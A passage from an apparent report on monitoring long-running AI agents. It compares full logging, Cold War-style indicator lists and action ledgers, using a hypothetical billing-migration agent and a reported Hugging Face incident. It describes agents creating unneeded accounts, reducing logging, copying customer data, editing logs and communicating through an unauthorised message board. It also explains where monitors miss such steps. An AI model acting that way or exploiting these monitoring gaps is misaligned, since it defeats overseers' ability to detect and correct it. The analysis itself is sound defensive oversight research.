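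Agents are easy to misidentify when many of them share an account. In the Exchange case, US officials advised other agencies to look for mailbox access by unexpected applications, which is possible only if the log records which application was used. The log also needs to come from something the agent does not control. Investigators who re-enacted part of the Exchange intrusion concluded that the intruders could not have avoided leaving entries in the mail-access log, because the mail service wrote it. In the Hugging Face incident, agents often edited log files they could reach, but this did not affect the transcripts METR read, which were recorded by a different mechanism. The agents also falsified some entries by other means, although METR found only small and obvious tests of this.

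A log of text is complete only if the agent works in text. Today agents usually store memories as notes or summaries in ordinary language, which the log can copy. *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AISI report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, lists memory architectures as one of five sources of evidence for oversight. Drawing on interviews with 25 experts, the report concludes that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode without effective intervention.

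Suppose the migration agent stored its memories as lists of numbers, like the 16 vectors in the monitor that Hong and colleagues built. A text log would show that the agent saved something at hour 11 and loaded it at hour 30, but not what it was. The company could store the numbers too, but people couldn't read them, and the company would probably need the same version of the model to find out how they affected the agent. Even researchers at the company that made the model may not have access to it. METR couldn't question the main model in the Hugging Face incident because OpenAI had shut it down and blocked its own researchers from accessing it.

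### Cheap to store, expensive to reread

Storage is rarely a good reason to discard text. At about four bytes a token, a trajectory of 500,000 tokens takes up two megabytes, and a million of them take up two terabytes:

1,000,000 × 500,000 tokens × 4 bytes = 2,000,000,000,000 bytes

If storage costs two cents per gigabyte a month, keeping a million runs would cost $40 a month, or $480 a year. The log needs to hold each step only once, even though the agent re-sends its history with every call. Images and copies of files would add a lot, but even if they made the average trajectory a hundred times larger, the bill would be only $48,000 a year.

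Reading the same million trajectories costs far more than storing them. They contain 500 billion tokens, so at $1 per million input tokens, one pass costs $500,000, about as much as storing the text for a thousand years. A second question may need another pass. METR used roughly $400,000 of computing credits on about 1,300 transcripts, or about $300 each. At that rate, a million would cost $300 million. The comparison is rough because METR's transcripts were unusually long, it searched each of them many times, and the total includes work on the message board.

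Speed is also a limit. OpenAI eventually let METR process 400 million tokens a minute, enough to get through 500 billion tokens once in about 21 hours. At METR's initial rate, a tenth of that, one pass would take almost nine days. People read even more slowly. METR's analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages of findings, and for three of the twelve searches the investigators didn't have time to read much of the results from the full set. They also found that the model doing the reading made errors they didn't catch for some time, and that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing.

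So a company that stores everything still has to choose what to read, especially as models make more mistakes on long inputs. Unlike a company that filters, it can choose again later. It can also make the first choice with little computation, because an ordinary program can search two terabytes of text for a name or an address without any model reading it. OpenAI's broad search worked this way. It looked for a short string of characters in the message board's address, the sort of detail that a summary of an agent's work would leave out. But a text search works only when someone knows what to look for, and the five odd steps in the migration share no obvious string.

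### Privacy, the law and expiry dates

If the log of the billing migration keeps full file contents, it holds another copy of the customer table from hour 30, even after the agent cleans up its temporary folder. It might also hold a password from the payroll settings in hour 3. A company that logs every agent this way gradually builds a second, easily searchable collection of its most sensitive data.

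In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts keeping everything. It limits personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose, a principle called data minimisation, and does not allow organisations to keep it in identifiable form for longer than that purpose requires. The main argument for full logging is that someone may have a question later, which hardly counts as a stated purpose. Investigating misconduct by AI agents is a better one, but the company would still have to explain why that requires keeping details such as the home addresses in the customer table.

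Under the EU AI Act, systems classed as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The companies that provide these systems and the organisations that use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Most of these duties were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind, so a company planning its logs needs to check which date is in force.

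The two laws conflict less than they seem to. The AI Act requires logs of events that help people identify risks and monitor the system, which is much less than every word of every tool output. It also might not cover the migration, because moving a billing database isn't on its list of high-risk uses. The GDPR would apply if the customers were in Europe. So for many coding agents, European law may restrict full logging without requiring any logging.

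Supporters of full logging can partly answer the privacy objection with access controls, where the system records everything but lets very few people read it and keeps a second log of who did. METR's investigation worked roughly like this. The investigators read unredacted transcripts on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published, including all but thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. This protected confidential material but gave the company under investigation a say in what outsiders could learn. Access controls also do nothing for data minimisation, because the stored data can still be stolen or obtained by court order.

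Retention tiers deal with that more directly. A company could keep the bare facts of each action for years, the full text of outputs for some months, and copies of files with personal data for a few weeks. The Exchange case suggests that the bare facts can be very useful, since the State Department's rules relied on which applications were accessing which mailboxes, not on what the emails said. A company could also replace customers' names with codes as the data enters the log, giving each customer one consistent code so that an investigator can still follow their record through the run. These measures are also filters, but they select by type of data, so nobody has to guess which step will matter.

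The hardest part is choosing the expiry dates. On 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, the first event in its timeline was 91 days old. A 30-day limit would have deleted everything before 20 June, while the AI Act's six months would have preserved the whole timeline. Six months would have been too short for the stolen Microsoft key. Microsoft suspects, but has no direct evidence, that the theft goes back to an earlier break-in by the same group between April and August 2021. That was almost two years before anyone noticed the intrusion into the mailboxes. A company can suspend deletion once it suspects a run, but this saves the full record only if it does so before the first entries expire.

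## Watching for a list of indicators

A search of the log finds only what someone has thought to look for. To make an indicator list, someone writes down, before the billing migration starts, the steps an agent would probably take if it were preparing to do harm. The monitor then watches for those steps. Whoever wrote the list has already decided whether a new account matters, so nobody has to judge that at hour 11. The monitor also needs little working memory, because ten entries and the times of any matches fit on half a page whether the run lasts an hour or a week.

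### How analysts make the lists

*Warning Intelligence*, Grabo's short guide from 1987, traces indicator lists to the threats of the late 1940s, especially the Soviet blockade of Berlin. Small groups of American analysts began informally listing activities that might come before a war. The first lists, from about 1948, treated the communist countries as a single bloc. In the 1950s analysts added special lists for places such as Berlin and the Taiwan Strait, until the agencies tried to replace them with a few agreed lists. Analysts also wrote separate lists for the Soviet Union and China after the two countries fell out.

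Any country preparing for war has to do certain things and will probably do others, so analysts can list many of these actions beforehand. They try to be specific. Grabo writes that where a first draft might have "mobilization of manpower", the finished list may have a dozen or more separate steps. Lists therefore became very long, and agencies sometimes issued short versions with only the most urgent items.

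The entries come from three sources. The first is logic and long precedent, since every army has to supply its troops, move or alert them, and order the attack. The second is the adversary's doctrine, meaning what analysts know about how it organises and trains its forces. Most of the refinements come from this source. The third is what the country did in a recent war or crisis, which Grabo thought no amount of theory could replace. American analysts learned a good deal about how the Soviet army mobilised from the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, and they revised their lists accordingly. A crisis that ends peacefully is less useful, because nobody can be sure afterwards which steps were real preparations for war.

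Analysts used to sort the entries by time as well, from long-range preparations, such as building submarines, through intermediate ones to short-range ones, such as issuing ammunition. But the timing turned out to be unreliable. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had moved to the border in early May, and one regiment reportedly received its ammunition on 9 May and then had to give it back. In Hungary in 1956, the Soviet army made all its preparations in a few days. Reports could also arrive weeks late, so a step that looked new might have been under way for some time. By the time Grabo wrote her textbook, most lists had dropped the time phases, along with some preparations that were too slow to be of much use as indicators.

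There is even less reason to keep them when monitoring agents, because an agent can use an account a second after creating it or leave it unused for thirty hours.

### Why decide in advance

Grabo observed that analysts in wartime nearly always draw the right conclusion from a large build-up of forces. Before a war, a surprising number of them offer other explanations for the same evidence, some of them quite implausible. Writing the list early helps because analysts have to decide what would count as a warning before there is a crisis to explain away. A monitor has a similar problem by hour 11 of the migration. It has read ten hours of competent work with a sensible reason for every step, so it may be inclined to accept the next reason too.

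A list also shows which expected steps haven't been observed, which someone reading only a stream of events could miss. A blank entry may mean that the step hasn't happened or that nobody has looked for it. Grabo describes analysts using their lists to find gaps in collection. Blanks should be more informative about an agent than they were about the Soviet Union, because Cold War analysts rarely had anything close to a complete record. If a complete log of an agent's actions contains no command that sends data outside the company, the agent probably hasn't sent any with the tools the log covers.

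A list also lets several monitors check for the same indicators. If one monitor gives the migration a suspicion score of 0.4 and another gives it 0.7, a reader can't tell from the scores what they disagree about. If both fill in the same ten-item list, the reader may find that they agree on nine items and differ on the tenth because one of them accepted the agent's reason for the second account.

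Grabo also thought that analysts learn by writing a list, which may be the largest benefit. They have to study in detail what the adversary would need to do, and they learn from each other. She thought the time would probably not be wasted even if nobody used the list afterwards.

### Kuwait, 1990

Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on 2 August 1990 is a good test because American agencies had set up a formal watch for it months earlier. According to a chronology later published by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), Central Command, the American military headquarters for the region, defined Iraq as a "warning problem" on 24 April. The term means a set of detectable events that might lead to a threat or crisis. This also raised the priority of collecting intelligence on Iraq. DIA and the military commands began watching for preparations for war, and rated the danger on a scale from IV, a potential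 threat, to I, a clear and immediate one.

On 17 July Saddam Hussein publicly attacked Kuwait's oil policy, and the first unconfirmed reports of a troop build-up arrived. Over the next two weeks, the watch and DIA's ordinary reporting diverged.

| Date | What analysts observed | What the warning system did | What other DIA reports concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–21 July | Armoured forces near the border, without supply units | Raised the level to III | Iraq was unlikely to use significant force |
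| 22–25 July | 305 tanks, 198 artillery pieces and a new supply site | Raised the level to II and warned that Iraq had enough force in place | Iraq could take all of Kuwait in five days but probably wouldn't use force |
| 27 July | Supplies for the Republican Guard moving south | Stayed at II | Tensions were subsiding |
| 30 July–1 August | Artillery moving into forward positions | Raised the level to I and warned that an invasion was imminent | Some military action was likely if Kuwait stood firm |

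The supply units show why it is useful to record an indicator that has not yet appeared. On 21 July analysts recorded that the tanks had arrived without the support they would need for an offensive, which was a fair reason to doubt that an invasion was coming. Within two days they reported a supply site near the border, and by 27 July the main supply columns were on their way. Anyone following the list could see that one of the better arguments against an invasion no longer held.

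On 25 July, eight days before the attack, members of the Senate intelligence committee asked what the indicators of an invasion would be. A DIA analyst replied that they had already been seen. In another assessment that day, the DIA still called the use of force unlikely. The next day Kuwait partly stood down its army.

Charles Allen was then the national intelligence officer for warning, a post that had taken over direction of the national warning effort some years after the Watch Committee, an older interagency group, closed in 1975. *When Will We Listen?* (Mitzel, 1997), an Air War College paper, draws on an interview with him. Allen concluded about a week ahead that Iraq would invade Kuwait, mainly from pictures of the preparations and from the number and position of the troops. The force was much larger than Iraq needed to seize Kuwait's share of the oilfield on the border, the limited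 attack that many people thought possible. But he couldn't persuade the government. President Bush's advisers preferred the personal judgement of Arab leaders, who thought Saddam was bluffing. As late as 31 July, the king of Jordan and the president of Egypt were still assuring the Americans of this.

Allen's evidence was what any list of invasion indicators would include, and hardly anyone disputed it. But a bluff begins in much the same way as an attack. A government that wants to frighten its neighbour also sends tanks to the border, and more tanks make the threat more convincing. Supply columns and forward artillery are stronger evidence of an invasion because they are more useful for invading than for threatening, but the last of these moved only on 1 August. The list directed attention and showed the gaps, but it didn't settle what Iraq intended, and the people who had to decide had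 already formed a view about that.

DIA compiled this record itself after the event, and Grabo warns that agencies tend to exaggerate in retrospective accounts what they knew at the time. This chronology is easier to trust because it also includes DIA's mistaken forecasts.

Mitzel thinks analysts were watching for the wrong things. He argues that Saddam's speeches alone should have made an invasion look nearly certain by 17 July. Allen told him that the speeches had not been a defining part of his own analysis. Mitzel's claim of near-certainty is too strong, because he chose his quotations knowing that the invasion had happened. But he has a point that lists of indicators favour things people can count, such as tanks, over things they have to interpret, such as speeches. An agent's visible reasoning is the equivalent of those speeches.

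### Lists for AI monitors

AI monitors already use several kinds of lists, although their designers seldom call the items indicators. The broadest lists contain harm categories, which are types of misconduct such as stealing data or weakening security. Designers put these categories in the monitor's prompt, and the model checks whether the trajectory contains any of them. Anthropic's summarising system, for instance, gave its first model a description of known harms. Each category names the harmful act itself, as "invasion" would in Grabo's work, so the model has to work out which earlier steps would point to that act.

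A written rubric is more specific because it ties scores to described conduct. Desai and colleagues used one in their audits, a suspicion scale that included a score for a first apparent attempt to cheat the tests. That score is close to an indicator in Grabo's sense because it describes something that may come before the harm.

The most specific lists are rules that an ordinary program applies to each tool call. The State Department's rule that exposed the Exchange intrusion checked entries in a mail log in much the same way. A rule takes almost no compute, always produces the same result for the same input, and can stop an action before it happens.

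A monitor looking for "stealing data" would probably pass the second service account in the migration, because creating an account isn't stealing data. A monitor with a rubric that mentions unnecessary accounts would notice it, but would then have to decide whether the tests really needed one, and the agent has given it a reason to say yes. A rule that matches any command for creating an account would flag it whatever the agent said, but would also flag every honest agent that creates an account. Making an entry more specific leaves less to the monitor's judgement, so an agent is less able to persuade it to overlook something, but the monitor is also less able to recognise an innocent case.

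### Ten indicators for the migration

The three sources carry over to agents fairly well. We can use logic to infer what any thief of customer data would have to do. Knowledge of how agents work, including their tools, their helpers and the notes they keep after compaction, takes the place of military doctrine. Evidence of past conduct comes from incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, which involved an unauthorised message board and edited log files. A list for the migration might look like this.

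| | Indicator | Source | Match among the five odd steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads a password or key for a system outside its task | Logic | Hour 3, if the payroll settings contained one |
| 2 | Creates an account that the task does not call for | Logic | Hour 11 |
| 3 | Copies customer records to a machine outside the company | Logic | None |
| 4 | Allows connections to an outside address that nobody has approved | Logic | Hour 43 |
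| 5 | Compresses or encrypts customer records | Logic | None |
| 6 | Saves access details in notes for its own later use | How agents work | None |
| 7 | Starts another agent with wider permissions than its own | How agents work | None |
| 8 | Schedules a program to run after the task ends | How agents work | None |
| 9 | Edits or deletes the record of its own actions | Past incidents | None |
| 10 | Contacts other agents through an unauthorised channel | Past incidents | None |

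The list catches the new account and the new outside address, and perhaps the payroll settings. It misses the reduced logging at hour 19, because the invoice module's log isn't a record of the agent's actions. It also misses the copied customer table at hour 30, because the temporary folder was on one of the company's machines. A relevance filter would have been more likely to keep the copying of that table than any other step.

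Both gaps are easy to close by widening entry 9 to cover any reduction in logging and entry 3 to cover any copy of customer records. But moving a billing system consists largely of copying customer records, so the wider entry 3 would match hundreds of legitimate steps. Also, anyone who has seen the five steps can write a list that catches them all, but whoever writes a real list has to choose the wording before the run.

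### What nobody wrote down

Grabo accepted that no list is complete and that every crisis includes actions nobody had anticipated. Adding an eleventh entry for "anything else suspicious" may help, but to apply it the monitor has to judge relevance as information arrives, which the list was supposed to make unnecessary.

*Indications and Warning Methodology for Strategic Intelligence* (Kimmelman, 2017) argues that Cold War indicators, which followed the movements of states and armies, are no longer sufficient. It proposes organising the list around the person who might act, under the headings of motive, conditions, opportunity, triggers and trajectory. This list would miss much less, but it would be much harder to tell when an item on it had been met, because possible indicators such as rising social media activity or changes in food prices also appear in many places where nothing is about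 to happen.

Dividing the work is probably a better answer. Proctor distinguishes transition warning, which closely follows specific known threats, from exploratory warning, which tries to understand how the range of threats is changing. An indicator list is a tool for transition warning, and somebody else has to do the exploratory kind. For agents, people could read trajectories without a list and turn whatever surprises them into new indicators. If the company has kept its old trajectories, it can then search them for the new indicators, as METR did for tampering. Cold War analysts could revise their lists too, but they couldn't observe last year's troop movements again.

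A list can also fail when the adversary does something everyone had thought of. In the summer of 1961, East Germany was losing many refugees to the West through Berlin. It could close the border around Berlin to keep its citizens from reaching the city, or it could close the border between East and West Berlin. American analysts carefully examined the available indications, which pointed to the first option. That option was less drastic and would not have broken the four-power agreements on the city. On 13 August, after making preparations almost in front of Western patrols, East Germany closed the border inside Berlin.

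Grabo, who often complained that people ignored warnings, found almost no ignored evidence in this case. The analysts were misled partly because they had better sources in East Berlin than anywhere else in the communist world and expected a leak. The migration list has the same weakness. Seven of its ten entries would fit the theft of customer data, so the monitor will tend to treat whatever it ticks as a sign of theft. But an agent preparing to keep a copy of itself running after the job might also create an account and open an outside connection.

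### How few of the boxes anyone ticks

Grabo writes that even a major crisis may involve only a small fraction of the steps on a comprehensive list, and that the best intelligence service will observe only a fraction of those. In 1962 the Soviet Union sent thousands of combat troops to Cuba, with tanks, missiles and aircraft, and no rumour of the preparations at home reached the West. American analysts learned of the movement only from what they could see at sea and in Cuba.

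Full logging answers only one of the two parts of this objection. With a complete record of tool calls, a monitor can observe nearly every listed step that the agent takes through its tools, but the agent still needs only a few of those steps. An agent that has an account and an open connection might not need to encrypt anything, start a second agent or edit a log to commit a theft, so it could show only two of the ten indicators. A rule such as raising the alarm at five indicators would miss it.

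Lowering the threshold brings false alarms. Suppose that each of the ten indicators appears in 5% of honest runs, independently of the others. The chance that an honest run ticks at least one is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

so among 1,000 honest runs about 400 would tick at least one box. About 86 would tick two or more, and about 12 would tick three or more. The migration, with two clear ticks and a possible third, would be somewhere in that crowd. A company can at least measure these rates by running the list over old trajectories that it has good reason to think were honest, and then drop or reword the entries that match too often. It should also look at which entries tend to appear together, because they aren't really independent. An agent that has to set up a test system may well create an account and open a connection for the same innocent reason.

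### Operation RYaN

The KGB, the Soviet security service, built a much longer list on much less evidence. In May 1981 its chairman, Yuri Andropov, told his officers that their main objective was not to miss Western preparations for a nuclear strike. The resulting project was called RYaN, after the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack". The National Security Archive (2018), an American research institute, describes a February 1983 directive that gave KGB officers abroad twenty tasks, such as reporting on the amount of blood in blood banks and the activities of church leaders. The Archive considers many of these very poor indicators, although others, such as activity at missile depots, might have shown that an attack was coming.

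By the following year the KGB had expanded the list into a catalogue, *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984), which covers political, military, intelligence, civil defence and economic activity. Officers were to watch for an unusual number of official cars parked at the White House, government staff working in the evenings and on Sundays, cancelled trips, and officials all leaving a reception early.

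*Forecasting Nuclear War* (Schaefer, Jones and Fischer) counts 292 indicators. Many were things that people could see and count, because the KGB and its East German partners had no agents close enough to an American decision to launch. Some, such as the mass slaughter of cattle, reflected how the Soviet bloc itself would prepare for war. A study by the CIA (1997) adds that memories of Hitler's surprise attack in 1941 influenced the operation. The list therefore drew heavily on Soviet habits and the memory of 1941, but it needed to draw on American doctrine and conduct.

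The length of the list made things worse. If each of 292 indicators had appeared by chance on just 1% of ordinary days, about three would have appeared on an average day, and only about one day in twenty would have had none. Many of the indicators also measured the same thing. Any serious crisis in Washington, over hostages or the budget, could fill the car parks, keep the lights on and cancel the trips at once. Schaefer and colleagues found no sign that the KGB ranked or weighted the entries, and it apparently never fully dealt with the problem of false positives. The documents also don't show how many matches the KGB would have taken to mean war.

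The catalogue also made some innocent explanations useless. One entry covers troops held at higher readiness "under the pretext to conduct exercises", so a real exercise would also count as evidence. In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which its headquarters practised the release of nuclear weapons. The exercise and the larger series it belonged to included protective suits, a new message format and a big airlift of troops, all of which resembled entries in the later catalogue.

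According to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who was secretly working for Britain, Moscow required its officers abroad to report alarming information even if they didn't believe it. Moscow was then alarmed by their reports and asked for more.

Sources disagree about how dangerous this became. The National Security Archive thinks the documents confirm that senior Soviet officials feared an attack in 1983 to varying degrees, though it finds no evidence that they were about to launch one themselves. Miles argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that RYaN was still far from operational during Able Archer and didn't raise any alarm. The dates partly support him, since the full catalogue is from 1984 and East Germany began systematic collection only in 1985. RYaN is therefore weak evidence that an indicator list nearly started a war. It is better evidence of how a bad list works in practice,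 because some of the people running it saw the problem. In August 1984 Markus Wolf, the head of East German foreign intelligence, wrote that they would constantly have to assess whether developments amounted to a real crisis.

Later the project failed in the opposite way. Its monthly reports continued until April 1989, even though the superpowers had by then agreed to scrap a whole class of missiles. Vadim Bakatin, the last chairman of the KGB, recalled it as window dressing, with regular reports that one country or another was not planning to drop nuclear bombs in the next few days. An AI monitor that fills in the same form for thousands of honest runs could easily end up producing equally empty reports.

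### Grabo's verdict on ticking boxes

Grabo worked in warning for three decades and helped write these lists, but she concluded that "mere ticking off of items" had never yet given a government warning of an attack and never would. She wrote that a list is of little use in quiet times except to reassure people, and that a real warning crisis came perhaps twice a decade. Officers in the field kept their copies in a safe. When something began to happen, they needed precise instructions about what to look for in their own area rather than a long general document to reread.

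The correct warning on 1 August 1990 came from a system built on indicators, but the analysts had done more than count them. They had worked out what the artillery was for and what it meant once the supplies had arrived. Someone has to do the same with the indicators ticked at hours 11 and 43 of the migration, by asking what the agent could do with both the account and the connection that it couldn't do with either alone.

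AI monitors also don't take part in writing the list, which Grabo thought was the most useful part of the exercise. Analysts who had helped write a list rarely needed to consult it, because they recognised a relevant report when they saw one. A model given ten finished entries in its prompt misses the discussion behind them. Telling it why each entry is there might help it recognise a near miss, such as the invoice log.

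She also said that analysts could borrow the list's general headings for parts of their files, but that they usually shouldn't file reports under its specific items and should always be free to add new headings. This applies directly to a monitor's memory. If the monitor's notes consist only of the ten entries, it has nowhere to record the reduced logging or the copied customer table, and by hour 43 it will have no note of either.

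## Recording every action briefly without judging it

A ledger of the billing migration would have one line for each of the 1,500 calls, including the one that reduced logging and the one that copied the customer table. Warning analysts kept a similar record long before AI agents existed. Grabo, who thought little of checklists, preferred it to every other method she knew.

### The indications chronology

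She called it an indications chronology. Analysts list in order every development, reported fact, alleged plan or rumour that might be a sign of aggression, along with anything else that looks abnormal. They include an item if it could bear on the threat, even remotely, and they don't have to show that any two items are connected.

Each entry is short. The analyst dates it by when the event happened, because reports of events that happened on the same day may arrive weeks apart, and a list in order of arrival would hide the coincidence. The analyst also marks doubtful items and, where it helps, gives the source. Grabo wanted the chronology to include important actions by the analyst's own side, since these may have provoked the adversary or may explain its actions.

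Most of this carries over to agents. The user's instructions correspond to the actions of the analyst's own side. A tool's output is usually a good source for what happened, and a stronger one than the agent's account of its reasons. Part of a chronology for the migration might look like this.

| Hour | Entry | Source | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | User asked for tests of the invoice module | User's message | Confirmed |
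| 11 | Agent created a second service account | Tool result | Confirmed |
| 11 | Agent said that the tests needed an account of their own | Agent's reasoning | Unconfirmed |

Because the reason has its own line, a later reader can accept that the account exists without also accepting the explanation for it.

Grabo's main argument for the method was that crises usually build over many months, and the link between old and new information may become obvious once someone puts it in date order. Several preparations that began at about the same time may also reveal when a government made its decision. If the migration agent had created the account, reduced the logging and copied the table within an hour of reading a particular web page, a chronology would show that, and an investigator would want to read the page.

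The chronology can also include items that the analyst didn't understand or know where to file. Grabo valued this because, although many anomalies lead nowhere, "all crises are made up of anomalies".

Yet few analysts kept a chronology, mainly, Grabo thought, because it took so much time and care. Her 1987 guide says that in a crisis, when a chronology would be most useful, current analysts have to read everything that comes in, write more assessments, attend more meetings and answer more questions. A model can do this work quickly. In *Write Once, Check Many*, a study by Ashwin Nagarajan and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, a small model running on workstation graphics cards took an average of 81 seconds to write up one agent's run.

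Critics complained that chronologies make unrelated events look connected simply because they happened at the same time. Grabo agreed that this was a fair criticism if an analyst included everything to support an alarming theory. But she replied that after a crisis, people nearly always judged more of the information relevant than they had during it. She blamed the slow recognition of Soviet plans for Cuba in 1962 largely on a failure to connect events in the Soviet Union, Germany and Cuba.

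Her reply is weaker than it looks, because it draws on periods that ended in a crisis. A chronology of a quiet year would also be full of anomalies, but nobody counts how many of those meant nothing. A ledger of every action partly avoids this problem by including the routine work. If the entries around hour 11 show the agent setting up a test database and loading sample invoices, the new account looks much less odd than it would in a list of anomalies alone.

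### Writing the record before the rule exists

Nagarajan and colleagues started with a company that has stored thousands of agent runs and adopts a new rule after an incident. The rule might be that agents may not email anyone the user hasn't mentioned. To find out which old runs broke it, a monitor would normally have to reread all of them, and reread them again for the next rule.

They had a writer model read each run once and write a ledger, without seeing any rule. Later, a reader model receives the ledger and one rule, and decides whether the agent broke it:

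ℓ = W(x)

(v, s) = R(p, ℓ)

Here x is the trajectory, ℓ the ledger and p the rule, which the paper calls a policy. The reader returns a verdict, v, and a suspicion score, s, from 1 to 10. Because p doesn't appear in the first line, the company can use the same ledger for rules that nobody has thought of yet. (Some of the same researchers had earlier tried ledgers on artificially lengthened transcripts, but had written those with particular attacks in mind.)

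Like ShadowMem's judge, the reader can't see the trajectory and depends on another model's notes. But here the model writing the notes has to describe every action, without commenting on whether it was allowed or suspicious.

The main tests used 900 trajectories, 300 from each of three collections. In SHADE-Arena, agents do office tasks such as handling email and spreadsheets, and in half of the sampled trajectories the agent also completed a hidden harmful task. τ-bench consists of customer service conversations with airlines and shops, and τ²-bench of conversations with a phone company. A typical SHADE-Arena trajectory had about 28,000 tokens, compared with under 4,000 for a typical customer service trajectory.

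Nagarajan and colleagues wrote three kinds of rule. Some forbid a single action, such as completing a purchase. Others forbid the same actions in plain words, without naming the tools. The rest combine several facts, such as whom the agent emailed and whom the user had mentioned, or the total of several payments. They wrote all three kinds for SHADE-Arena and τ-bench and the first two for τ²-bench, which made eight sets of rules. A program computed the right answers from the tool results, so they didn't depend on a model's judgment.

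The reader was Gemma 4 12B, a small open model with 12 billion parameters. It judged the same runs from five kinds of record.

| Record | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Narrative ledger | A prose account of each action in order, with its recipients, amounts, files and outcome |
| Structured ledger | Seven fixed sections: summary, background facts, actions, comparison of identifiers, who or what each action affected, number of operations, and the user's constraints |
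| Rule-based extraction | A program's list of tool calls, with any addresses, amounts, file paths and similar details it can recognise |
| Full action log | The user's messages and every tool call with its complete result |
| Rereading | The text of the run itself |

The same 12B model wrote both kinds of ledger. On SHADE-Arena, a check against one rule took about 2,100 tokens with the narrative ledger, 1,500 with the structured ledger, 29,000 with the full action log and 30,000 by rereading.

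### How well the reader did

The results below are AUC scores. AUC is the chance that a monitor gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen run that broke the rule than to one that didn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The last column is for a larger, 31-billion-parameter model from the same family.

| Rules | Narrative ledger | Structured ledger | Extraction | Rereading, 12B | Rereading, 31B |
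|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena, single action | 0.882 | 0.865 | 0.802 | 0.881 | 0.923 |
| SHADE-Arena, plain words | 0.891 | 0.862 | 0.800 | 0.836 | 0.898 |
| SHADE-Arena, combined facts | 0.777 | 0.705 | 0.624 | 0.706 | 0.713 |
| τ-bench, single action | 0.938 | 0.925 | 0.963 | 0.830 | 0.929 |
| τ-bench, plain words | 0.920 | 0.910 | 0.932 | 0.769 | 0.829 |
| τ-bench, combined facts | 0.825 | 0.846 | 0.496 | 0.823 | 0.905 |
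| τ²-bench, single action | 0.979 | 0.967 | 0.994 | 0.971 | 0.992 |
| τ²-bench, plain words | 0.966 | 0.917 | 0.980 | 0.816 | 0.969 |

On all eight sets, the 12B model scored at least as well with the narrative ledger as it did by rereading. The ledger's advantage was statistically significant on four of them: the combined rules on SHADE-Arena, the plain-worded rules on both customer service collections, and the single-action rules on τ-bench.

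The result on SHADE-Arena's combined rules is the most interesting for long runs, because no single step is enough to tell that the agent broke one of them. The reader scored 0.777 with the ledger and 0.706 by rereading. But almost all of that gain comes from one of the four rules, which forbids emailing people the user hadn't mentioned. On that rule the scores were 0.840 with the ledger and 0.591 by rereading. On a spending limit they were 0.965 and 0.924, and on the other two rules they were nearly equal. So the test shows that a ledger can help a great deal with one kind of comparison, but it is weak evidence about combinations of facts in general.

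When Nagarajan and colleagues set the threshold so that no more than 10% of innocent runs triggered an alarm, the ledger reader caught 60% of the violations of these combined rules. The same model caught 6% by rereading, and the 31B model caught 45%.

On τ²-bench, the 12B model's score for rereading fell from 0.971 to 0.816 when the rules no longer named the tools, while its score with the narrative ledger barely changed. This is probably because the writer had already described the tool calls in ordinary language. The ledger's stability is useful because people who write rules after an incident may well not know what the tools are called.

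A reader could also score well by ignoring the rule and judging whether a run looks suspicious. To test for this, Nagarajan and colleagues made small edits that reversed the right answer, such as moving a spending limit from one cent above the agent's purchase to one cent below it. The ledger reader got both versions right in 88% of pairs, compared with 60% when the 12B model reread the run and 92% for the 31B model. When an edit shouldn't have changed the answer, the ledger reader got both versions right in 74% of pairs, compared with 86% for rereading.

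Much of the narrative ledger's advantage over rereading may come from making the model pick out the relevant actions before it judges them. When the researchers made the 12B model list those actions from the raw run before giving its verdict, they no longer found a clear difference between the two methods. The model can do this without a ledger, but it then has to repeat the work for every rule, using about 30,000 tokens each time.

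When Nagarajan and colleagues added the full action log to the narrative ledger they gave the reader, the score fell from 0.777 to 0.691 on SHADE-Arena's combined rules and from 0.920 to 0.789 on τ-bench's plain-worded rules. Putting the log before the ledger recovered about half of the loss.

### Prose and fixed fields

On SHADE-Arena, the same writer kept far more detail when it wrote a narrative ledger in prose than when it filled in a structured one with fixed sections, though a form may seem safer because the model can't forget to fill in a section. Nagarajan and colleagues checked 611 successful actions that involved a recipient, an amount or a named file. The narrative ledger gave that detail in the same entry as the action for 71% of them, and the structured ledger did so for 30%. Training the writer on structured ledgers from a stronger model raised the structured ledger's figure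 to 57%.

In one run an agent made ten purchases, and the untrained writer's structured ledger put all ten on a single line without the amount spent, so a reader couldn't check whether the agent had stayed within a spending limit. Most of the details missing from all three kinds of ledger disappeared when the writer replaced a series of similar actions with a count.

Warning analysts have had the same trouble with reports that were true but not detailed enough. *A Handbook of Warning Intelligence*, the longer original of Grabo's textbook, describes how tourists saw Soviet forces moving into Poland in late July 1968, shortly before the invasion of Czechoslovakia. The tourists promptly told the US embassy, but in so little detail that analysts couldn't tell how many units were moving or how much of the traffic was combat troops rather than supplies.

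For the migration, the line "copied tables to temporary folders (40 times)" would be accurate but would hide the one copy that matters. The ledger needs to name the table and folder for each copy, even though this makes it longer and duller.

Other results suggest that the reader relies mostly on the list of actions. When the researchers removed the action section from the trained writers' structured ledgers, the reader's score on single-action rules fell from 0.901 to 0.685. Removing the summary or the background facts did not lower the score. The researchers also asked the untrained writer for a concise factual summary without judgement, and the reader scored 0.743 with it, against 0.882 with the narrative ledger. So leaving out judgement isn't enough if the writer still decides which actions to mention.

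The narrative ledgers were longer than the fixed-field ones, so some of their advantage may come from the extra space. On τ-bench's combined rules, which involve counting orders and adding up payments, the reader did slightly better with the fixed-field ledger, though the difference could be chance. The trained writers kept a lot of detail on SHADE-Arena, but on τ-bench's single-action rules they scored about 0.79, compared with 0.925 for the untrained writer. They had trained on other kinds of task, and what they learned didn't carry over well.

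### When a program is enough

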